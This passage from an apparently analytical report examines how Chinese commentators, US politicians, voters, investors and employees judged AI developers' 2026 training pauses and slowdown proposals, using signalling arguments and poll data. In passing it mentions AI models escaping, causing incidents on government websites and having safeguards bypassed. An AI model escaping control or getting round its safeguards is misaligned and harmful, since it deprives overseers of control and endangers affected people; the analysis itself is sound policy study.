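|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | No, disclosed afterwards | No |
| Anthropic's partial pause | No, disclosed afterwards | No |
| OpenAI's second pause | No, disclosed after five days | No |
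| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes, by asking governments to require it |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No, disclosed when it was under way | Yes |

Admitting evaluators is the only step that satisfies both rules, and the only one that drew something like a reply. It was also easy to match, since a developer can admit evaluators without losing any training time. Rivals in the arms cases, too, answered mostly when answering was easy. One instance can't show whether the step drew a response because it satisfied both rules or because it was easy to match.

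None of the steps depended on what rivals did. OpenAI would resume when its safeguards were ready, and Anthropic would begin pretraining when it was satisfied with its own progress. Both are sensible safety rules, but they gave a competitor no reason to join in, because its response would not have prolonged either pause. On the day Amodei disclosed the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should outstrip people, and called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

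Anthropic's January review gives it a chance to make rivals a conditional offer, which the earlier pauses did not. It could offer to pause for six more weeks, for example, if OpenAI and Google each postponed a comparable run and let evaluators confirm it. The offer might need government approval. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, and American competition authorities can object to a public invitation to restrict output even if no rival accepts it.

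## How Beijing read the American calls to slow down

The last step of Amodei's plan was for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. The same essay urged Washington to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Chinese officials and commentators responded within two days, and most of them said more about the chips than about the slowdown.

### Which ministry answered

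Reports differ on who responded to Amodei's essay for the Chinese government. Stan (2026) wrote in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. The ministry had used nearly the same words on 9 September, three days before Amodei published, in response to three American security agencies. The agencies had accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. The full text of the ministry's response, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), mentions neither Amodei nor a slowdown, so the remark was almost certainly not about his essay.

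The foreign ministry responded to the essay on 14 September, when a reporter asked its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about the calls from Amodei, Altman and Musk, and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. The Chinese report from the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), includes the question and Guo's short answer. He said that everyone should promote open and inclusive AI, and that spreading "threat narratives", confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance.

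Xinhua's English version, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), uses "fear-mongering" instead of "threat narratives". An English reader could easily conclude that Guo was dismissing fears about AI, but the Chinese phrase could equally refer to warnings about China, the part of the question that concerned his ministry. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown, and he did not say whether he thought Amodei was sincere. Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump ten days later, so the ministry had reason to avoid committing to a position.

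### Containment, profit, debt and fear

Newspapers and columnists were blunter. The *Global Times*, a nationalist state-run paper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial on 13 September, which Beijing Daily reprinted in *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026). The editorial cited three of his demands: no sales of high-performance chips or chipmaking equipment to China, action against distillation, and better protection of model weights against theft. It also objected that his plan would have the United States widen its lead first and only then seek a conditional agreement with China for both to slow down.

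The next day, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China in Amodei's essay and quoted his hope that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Beijing could not take that sentence as reassurance. But the editorial went too far when it said that Amodei wanted to exclude China from global AI governance. He had written that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told ABC News that Beijing was puzzled that Washington might want help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power. "What exactly does that cooperation look like?" she asked.

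The news site Guancha reported in *AI"踩不踩刹车"，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) that Amodei wanted any slowdown, at least in the near term, to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. He also wanted strict verification, in case China promised to slow down and didn't. Guancha concluded that he feared both losing control of AI and being overtaken by China.

The two fears are compatible because a lead gives a developer time to be careful. If American companies are nine months ahead, they can spend six of those months on safety and still be in front. But the slowdown would then end when China began to gain from it. A hostile United States would also accept a slowdown that never put its lead at risk, so by Kydd's reasoning Beijing could learn very little from it about American intentions, even if Amodei was sincere.

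Other commentators thought the companies were protecting their market. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation published on 18 September, Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could afford safety tests and outside audits while smaller ones would struggle. This argument would apply even if Amodei had never mentioned China, because it depends on the safety measures themselves. The reporters also compared Anthropic's words with its conduct. The company was seeking to raise $100 billion from a share sale and had agreed to buy computing worth $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion from Amazon.

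Those contracts are reasonable evidence that Anthropic did not expect to shrink, though it could use the chips to serve customers instead of training new models. The investigation's evidence on training was weaker. It cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work, and said the same of OpenAI, but by then both companies had paused some training.

*美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下"鸿门宴"* (2026), 李煜华's essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, put more weight on the financial strain of the race. It argued that if the leading laboratories all delayed their next models, their existing products would have longer to earn money and the next round of investment could wait. Investors expected Anthropic's revenue to reach about $190–200 billion in 2028, but in May 2026 it was running at only about $47 billion a year. This reading rests almost entirely on the companies' finances.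 It explains why they might want a joint slowdown, but 李 also wrote that OpenAI was in no position to slow down first, when OpenAI had already done so a few weeks earlier.

The title of 李's essay refers to the Hongmen banquet, a feast at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. Amodei had compared a limit on the speed of AI development to the Soviet–American talks on limiting strategic weapons. 李 expected that accepting such a limit would turn American tests and monitoring of computing power into the international rules, while refusing it would let Washington blame China for endangering everyone. Osgood had wanted the sender to leave the form of the reply open for much the same reason.

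Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, came closest to accepting that the fear was real. In *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (2026), he thought Amodei had run into a loss of control that he did not know how to handle, rather than suddenly discovered a sense of responsibility. He described American AI as an enormous brain on a feeble body, short of electricity, factories and practical uses. The next day, in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, Hu wrote that he believed Amodei wanted both to reduce the danger by slowing down and to turn the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI. He quoted the demands on chips, distillation and weights as proof of the second aim.

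Hu's second column shows that a rival can believe a developer is really afraid of AI and still not trust it. Hu believed Anthropic was afraid, but he also believed it would use a slowdown against its rivals, so more evidence of its fear would not have reassured him.

### If Amodei had left out the chips

Suppose a Chinese analyst wants to know whether an American essay on slowing down AI is mainly about safety or about containing China. Many Americans who worry about safety also support export limits, so assume that a safety-minded author would call for them with probability 0.4 and a containment-minded author with probability 0.9.

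| Belief beforehand that the author mainly wants safety | After an essay with the chip demands | After an essay without them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 86% |
| 10% | 5% | 40% |

By this estimate, the demands did considerable damage, but a distrustful analyst would still have suspected containment if Amodei had left them out. The analyst might also have suspected that he did so on purpose, which would make the omission less informative than in the table.

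OpenAI's actual pauses give a rough comparison, because they came without demands on China. In the business outlet Yicai, 刘 attributed the August pause directly to safety concerns, but ended by asking whether a company under pressure from investors would keep delaying for a risk it could not fully measure. The article did not suggest that the pause was aimed at China. 北京商报 covered the September pause largely as a technical failure and its repair, while 新智元 focused more on OpenAI's fundraising.

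Signalling theory would predict this difference, since a developer gives up something by pausing but almost nothing by publishing an essay. But the companies and the journalists covering them also differed. Business reporters were covering OpenAI, while the harshest articles about the essay came from a nationalist newspaper covering Anthropic. Hu noted that even Altman had not publicly attacked Chinese open-source models.

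Anthropic had also given Chinese readers reasons for distrust before September. In May it published a policy paper urging Washington to do more to slow Chinese AI, and Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed". Anyone who had read the policy paper would have remembered its demands even if the September essay had omitted them.

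Chinese commentators had also interpreted American release holds as containment, even when the holds came with no demands. An essay in China-US Focus treated Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners as an escalation of technological containment. In July, Hu Dingkun's *谁才是全球AI领域的"超级反派"？* (2026) described restricted American releases as "America First" applied to AI. These holds kept the best models from Chinese users while American companies and agencies used them. A training pause delays the next model for everyone, which probably did as much to spare OpenAI the charge of containment as what OpenAI gave up by pausing.

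### When observers take a company for its state

Some Chinese analysts doubt that a company like Anthropic can send a signal of its own. Stan quotes Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, who told the *Global Times* that an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation. The commerce ministry's statement of 9 September similarly accused Washington of tying the interests of certain companies to national security.

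Their evidence included the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 barring foreigners from two of Anthropic's models (Fudan University, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*, 2026). According to Wang and Zhang's *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (2026), Anthropic took the models offline worldwide because it could not practically check every user's nationality. Hu Dingkun wrote that later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the US government had reviewed. He also cited a *Financial Times* report that the National Security Agency was working with Anthropic to use Mythos for cyberattacks.

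The June order shows that Washington can overrule Anthropic, but not that it directs the company's essays or training schedule. Chinese writers have made this distinction themselves. Beijing Review (2026) presented the company's quarrel with the Pentagon as a case in which political power overrode technological ethics, and 李 described a struggle among the laboratories, their investors and the White House. Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). His statement suggests that the essay was not government policy.

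Still, suspicion of state control greatly weakens a company's signal. Suppose an independent company would pause with probability 0.6 if it were sincere and 0.1 if it were strategic. A pause would then multiply the odds of sincerity by six. A company under state direction would pause when its government wanted it to, say with probability 0.3, whether its executives were sincere or strategic. For an observer who is 80% sure that the state is in charge, the two probabilities become 0.36 and 0.26, and a pause multiplies the odds of sincerity by only about 1.4.

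The company's costs also look smaller, since losing $200 million might strain a business but would hardly matter to the American government. Even an observer who accepts that Anthropic is independent has to consider what Washington would do with its models later. An honest company can promise to hold back a capability, but after the June order it can't promise that its government will let it decide.

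A government could repair some of this by making the company's restraint a legal duty and showing others that it enforces the rule. On 30 August, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said the United States would have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before the two countries could hold substantive talks. Two weeks later, Amodei asked governments to require outside evaluators inside frontier laboratories. This would have met part of the condition, but the *Global Times* investigation treated audits as a barrier to competitors.

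### Chinese researchers who take the danger seriously

The essay met with hostility, but its critics did not reject the danger it described. Even the *Global Times* accepted in its editorial that fast progress in AI had brought a risk of losing control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the creation of CnAISDA, a Chinese AI safety body, as a victory for policy figures who had long warned of catastrophic risks. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019.

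The center's June 2026 report, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues), opens with an essay by the Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian that calls AI safety a field of cooperation the two countries should not neglect. When the *Global Times* consulted Xiao in September for its report on Amodei, Xiao pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These positions are consistent, since a researcher can think the danger is real and also notice that the person warning about it has a commercial interest.

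Dong Ting, also at Tsinghua, is more sceptical of how Americans discuss the danger. In *人工智能的最大风险是什么?*, Dong argues that talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents American technology companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. On this view, accepting that description gives those companies a privileged place in the solution.

Senior officials have voiced the fear too. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that worries about human extinction from AI, quotes Xi's call in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI compiled the memo to show that China is willing to coordinate, so its selection is one-sided. But ABC News reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security, who had no reason to please American safety advocates, also called for faster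 work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. Officials in Beijing evidently feared American AI policy as well as AI itself. On the day after Amodei's essay, a top Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

### What the two governments then did

At their September meeting in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to share information on the dangers of AI. The agreement came less than two weeks after Amodei's essay but was probably not a response to it. They had already agreed in May to hold government talks on AI, and officials had been preparing for those talks through the summer.

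Sharing information requires much less trust than slowing down, because neither side has to stop anything and each can decide what to disclose. It may still help. A government that learns how a rival's model escaped may conclude that its own companies' models could do the same, which would give it a reason to hold back whatever it thought of the other side's motives.

According to CISS, the American and Chinese governments increasingly agree that AI safety is important but trust each other less. American officials were considering extra security reviews of Chinese models. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after a Chinese government database listed a flaw in it as a backdoor. CISS warned that such measures could escalate and undermine the talks.

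Chinese developers did not visibly slow down after the summit. Moonshot, a Beijing laboratory, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and made its weights public on 4 November. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, and Bloomberg reported the company's claim that the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. These releases broke no promise, since the leaders had agreed to share information, not to limit development. They are also weak evidence of how Chinese companies judged the American pauses, because the training for an October release would have been well advanced by September.

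### Moonshot holds something back

With Kimi K3.1 Pro, Western observers had to interpret a Chinese developer's restraint, as Chinese commentators had interpreted the American calls to slow down in September. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The Next Web reported Moonshot's explanation that it wanted to limit misuse, and attributed the claim to the company in its headline, which read that Moonshot "says it cut its hacking skills".

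Moonshot's restraint was real but partial. The previous model had scored 33%, and the new one improved by 48 percentage points when it could have improved by 57.5, so the company gave up about a sixth of the possible gain. This could be seen as sincere, because customers pay for models that understand security and nobody had forced Moonshot to accept a lower score.

Pressure from Washington could support the suspicion that the company was acting strategically. After Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3, American officials and companies argued over whether Chinese laboratories had copied its abilities from American models by distillation, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions, according to CISS. A Chinese company facing sanctions and security reviews has a good reason to look responsible. Weakness is a less convincing explanation because a score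 of 81% is hardly poor, though a company could in principle blame a safety filter for a disappointing result.

Because Moonshot published the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and test whether it scores about 81%. They can't confirm the 90.5%, which depends on a version Moonshot did not release. Publishing the weights also lets an attacker train the model further on the material Moonshot left out and recover at least some of the missing ability. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos did not have this weakness, but Chinese commentators disliked them because they shut China out, whereas Moonshot's filter treated American and Chinese users alike.

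Moonshot, like Anthropic, can be mistaken for an arm of its government. Hu Xijin wrote that the deputy director of the CIA had recently called Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets for espionage. An American official who sees Moonshot as part of the Chinese state will want to know what Beijing gains from the filter and will give little weight to what the company lost. Moonshot could reduce some of that doubt by letting foreign testers compare the filtered and unfiltered versions, but it would have to show them the more dangerous model.

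## How Washington, voters, investors and employees read them

In the autumn of 2026, the US government rejected most of what American AI companies asked for, though Chinese commentators often treated those companies as an arm of the government.

### Trump and the lead over China

President Trump responded to Amodei's essay the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that the government could add guardrails but attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". In the days around OpenAI's second pause, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

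Trump said little about whether the companies were sincere. He thought the danger was exaggerated and that a slowdown would give up the lead. Anyone who believes both will reject a slowdown even if its sponsors, such as Amodei, are sincere. Proof of the danger might have changed Trump's mind.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. He argued that Amodei's inspections and release tests would work only for models that an owner can withdraw, so they would cripple American open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. China already led in open-weight models, and users had downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months.

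Amodei had tried to prevent this objection by including passages on chips and the American lead. They angered Beijing, whose commentators took them as proof of containment, and did not win over Washington, for which he had presumably written them.

Other politicians were less dismissive than Trump. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance was cautious and that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, mostly deferred to the White House, while Democrats pressed for a stronger response. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Rick Scott, another Republican senator, doubted that Congress could act, since it had failed to pass a budget.

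### "You are the frontier"

David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI czar until March and still advised Trump, made the best-known case against the companies. That weekend he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that the simplest way to avoid superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it" (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He refused to support an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them "form a cartel", or an approval process that would replace product liability. The conservative site Townhall described this as calling the companies' bluff (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026).

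Sacks was asking for a costly signal, which is fair to ask of someone who warns of disaster while continuing to develop AI. But a sincere developer may have a good reason not to stop alone, because that would remove only its own share of the danger. Suppose it would pay $2 billion to eliminate the danger from the whole race, and a pause would cost it $600 million.

| Who pauses | Share of the danger removed | Worth to the developer | Does it pause? |
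|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone, as one of five equals | 20% | $400 million | No |
| The developer alone, as a clear leader | 50% | $1 billion | Yes |
| The developer and its closest rival | 70% | $1.4 billion | Yes |

Sacks answered that the two companies are the frontier, which would put them in the lower rows. That is reasonable for a short pause, while nobody else is close enough to catch up, but less reasonable for a long one. The last row requires two competitors to agree to hold back, which is why the companies wanted protection from antitrust law.

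According to Guancha, he also said that trading some performance for reliability and predictability is good business. That weakens his own test, because if he is right, a developer that slows down gives up very little, and its pause is poor evidence that it is afraid.

Both companies had already paused some training after accidents when Sacks wrote, and they went further in the following months, but he did not change his position. When Amodei disclosed Anthropic's six-week delay on 30 November and proposed new laws in the same essay, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves, though he had never promised a law in exchange for a pause. He had already accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). That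 article was published on the day OpenAI disclosed its first pause.

The government did not offer much either. On 29 September the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The November elections may matter more than any pause, since Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (Parekh, 2026, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*).

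### Whether the November plan is capture

Sacks's second argument was that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would be too expensive for the many small models that businesses customise. He is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance costs $30 million a year, that is 0.06% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 30% for a start-up with $100 million.

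The most novel part of Amodei's plan is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. This would most slow the companies that have the strongest models and rely on them most for research, which in November 2026 meant Anthropic and OpenAI. It would hardly affect a small company that adapts other people's models. Still, if all the leading companies had to wait equally long, the one in front would tend to stay there.

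Congress could meet much of the objection by exempting small developers. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones people can download and alter, so the exemption would leave part of the danger unaddressed.

People who want strict rules share Sacks's suspicion. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, argued that Trump is a fool to think no regulation is needed, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not supply it. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the possibility that the companies simply wanted to block new competitors. Sacks concluded from this suspicion that Congress should leave the companies alone, while Noah concluded that someone else should write the law, so knowing the companies' motive doesn't tell a legislator whether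 a rule is good.

An AI bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in October gave the suspicion some support. The bill would have overridden some state laws, a step the company had broadly opposed, and Anthropic then backed away from parts of it. Anthropic said it opposes overriding state laws unless rigorous federal rules replace them. A company that wanted only more safety would have had little reason to include the provision before such rules existed.

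### The order of June 2026

Washington had already restricted Anthropic, a developer that warned about its own models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using them, including the company's own foreign staff. On 26 June, with both models still offline for everyone, Anthropic said the government would let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on general release a day later, according to Chatham House. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, but lost it within days of Anthropic's offer.

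A speculative essay, *The Munition in Every Press Release*, argues that Anthropic's own public statements supplied much of the government's case for restricting its models. The company had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release and had used Fable 5's guardrails as a selling point, so officials could quote the company in support of restrictions. The Commerce Department needed this support because it relied on a part of a 2018 export law that nobody had used in this way.

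The essay also gives good reasons for doubt. The department never published its letter. Anthropic said the letter cited unspecified security concerns linked to a report that someone had got around the model's safeguards. The timing fits that report better than it fits any change in the company's language. Many companies describe their products as dangerous without receiving such an order.

One of the essay's tests was whether other laboratories would face similar limits, and OpenAI did within weeks. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House asked the company to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. Although this was a request rather than an order, it suggests that officials were responding more to what the models could do than to Anthropic's advertising. Anthropic's warnings probably made the order easier to justify without causing it. Sacks objected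 to these limits too, so his later opposition to Amodei's plan was not just hostility to Anthropic.

The order may also have made warnings more believable, because a warning used to cost a company little or nothing. If an order would now cost a company $2 billion in lost sales, and a public warning raises the chance of one by eight percentage points, the warning costs $160 million on average. That is more than the $100 million that the opportunist in the earlier examples would gain from good press. But a sincere company faces the same cost, and might keep quiet about its next dangerous model.

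### What voters want and whom they trust

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The AP-NORC research centre asked 2,140 adults nationwide about the pace of AI development in the United States on 24–28 September, in a poll with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said it was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to AP's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

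CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In an August survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*.

Trump's China argument had limited appeal. Slightly fewer than half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll said competing with China was an extremely or very important goal for AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. In a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% preferred it to act independently.

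None of this shows that voters trust a company that slows down. OpenAI announced its second pause on the second day of the AP-NORC fieldwork, but the question was about the pace of AI, not about any company. Someone could answer "too fast" because they think OpenAI is reckless, and see the pause as an admission of that.

CBS News (2026) came closest to asking about motives, in a poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May with a margin of error of 2.7 points. It asked, "Do you think AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use to...?" Respondents could answer yes or no to each of four possible aims.

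| Aim | Said yes | Said no |
|---|---|---|
| Making people's tasks easier | 68% | 32% |
| Putting AI in the place of workers | 78% | 22% |
| Gaining more power for the companies | 78% | 22% |
| Advancing science and medicine | 71% | 29% |

At least 49% of respondents must have said that AI companies want both power and scientific progress. Majorities in both parties, 83% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans, said that the companies wanted power. But the question was about why companies promote AI, and no major poll published by early December 2026 seems to have covered why people think a company holds back. A useful poll would describe a real pause and have respondents choose whether the company's motive was fear of the danger, trouble keeping up or hope of an advantage.

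Voters can side with a developer without trusting it. People who think AI is moving too fast may support a law that Anthropic wants even if they assume Anthropic wants it for selfish reasons. Trust matters more when a company polices itself, because voters then have only the company to rely on. A voluntary pause that reassures them might even reduce the pressure for a law.

### When a good deed also pays

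In four experiments reported in *Tainted Altruism* (2014), George Newman and Daylian Cain found that people often think worse of a good deed done partly for gain than of a purely selfish act. In one experiment, participants read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Those who read that she worked at a homeless shelter rated him less moral than those who read that she worked at a coffee shop, though only the shelter helped anyone in need. People who read both versions judged him about equally moral in each.

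Newman and Cain suggest this happens because a mixed motive makes people imagine a purer one, while plain selfishness does not. Another of their experiments concerned the clothing company Gap, which donated half the profits from one line of products to fighting AIDS and other diseases. People were less critical of Gap for keeping the other half when the researchers reminded them that it could have donated nothing.

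If the same holds for AI developers, a pause with an obvious commercial benefit could earn a company less respect than no pause at all. The Gap result suggests that reminding people the company could have continued would help. Newman and Cain's subjects were judging charity, though, and people may be more forgiving of a company that merely avoids doing harm.

Admitting that restraint benefits the company may also help. Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier, in *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003), found that self-interest alone did not make people think less of a company. Their opinion fell when the company obviously stood to gain but claimed to be acting only for the public. Altman or Amodei might therefore lose less goodwill by saying that a safer model is also easier to sell.

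Publicity can make suspicion worse. Philip Morris, the tobacco company, gave $75 million to charity in 1999 and then spent $100 million advertising its donations. In three experiments published in 2006, Yeosun Yoon, Zeynep Gürhan-Canli and Norbert Schwarz found that when a good cause was closely tied to a company's business, hearing about it from the company could make people like the company less. A company could avoid this by spending more on the cause than on advertising it. A developer that publishes two long essays and gives a round of interviews about a six-week delay may come close to putting more into publicity than into the delay.

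### What investors made of the pauses

Anthropic is the only developer whose share price reacted to its own delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei disclosed it, but this is weaker evidence of how investors judged the delay than it seems. If the delay pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, and investors discount future profits by 10% a year, it would lower the company's value by only about 1%. A fall that small would be undetectable on a day when other news moved the price by fifteen times as much. The main risk to shareholders is that a rival takes customers during the delay, and they evidently didn't expect that to cost much.

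OpenAI has no public share price, so the closest evidence of how investors reacted is its fundraising talks that autumn. The pauses had not made those investors withdraw, but nobody knows what they would have offered if OpenAI had not paused.

Investors may also take a warning as good news. As *The Munition in Every Press Release* points out, a model too dangerous to release is presumably ahead of its competitors, so a warning that alarms regulators can also attract investors. But a company whose valuation does not suffer may find it harder to convince rivals, who can reasonably conclude that it gave up very little.

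### What employees add

Employees supported a slowdown before their chief executives called for one in September. On 28 July, staff at the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories include Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). More than 1,200 employees signed within two days, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

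In *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, Zahn (2026) suggested that anyone who thought the warnings were mostly marketing could now read the names of insiders who agreed with them. The signatures are fair evidence of sincerity, because more than a thousand people at competing companies are unlikely to be faking the same fear. They are weaker evidence of the danger, because the signatories read the same research and talk to each other, so their signatures aren't 1,200 separate judgements. People who were already worried about AI may also have been more likely to join these companies.

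The letter was not entirely independent of management either. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Its request also served the employers, since the letter acknowledged that no single laboratory could realistically slow down alone. An employee could sign it without criticising anything their own company was doing.

Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic with a widely shared warning that uncontrolled AI could end the world. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Sacks and others in Silicon Valley said Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that want government controls. Coxon denied it. Even if the claim were true, coordination would explain the publicity better than the resignation.

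The best evidence from insiders came in November. VandeHei and Allen summarise a report by their Axios colleague Madison Mills that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. Some wanted to stop training new ones. Neither company had an obvious interest in spreading this view, since it implied they might not be able to sell their best models, and Anthropic's shares had begun trading only five days earlier. Amodei then confirmed part of the report, writing that Anthropic had delayed both training and releases. "Many" is vague, and the anonymous sources may be unusually worried. Still, the report makes it harder to believe that either company invented its fear for the public.

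### Telling everyone at once

By October, politicians of both parties were criticizing how AI executives talked. In *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), lawmakers object that the executives alternate between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, took the executives' words as proof that the public could not trust billionaires with its safety. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, had written to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in August that their companies were "losing control" of the technology.

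The alternation arises partly because the companies are addressing investors and employees at the same time. Investors want a valuable next model, and employees want the company to take the danger seriously. Regulators also noticed that bad news tended to come out on Friday evenings, and wondered whether the companies were managing their reputations before selling shares or were just inexperienced.

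Anthropic lost trust in this way that autumn. Amodei attended the White House gathering of 29 September without mentioning that his company's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published an account on the evening of Friday 9 October. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after completing its reviews.

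Both accounts may be true, since a careful company checks its facts before reporting an incident. But OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents four days before the gathering, before its own review was finished. Anthropic could have told officials privately that it was looking into something. That would have risked a false alarm, but Anthropic would not have been asking the government to trust its warnings while the government was still unaware of its accidents.
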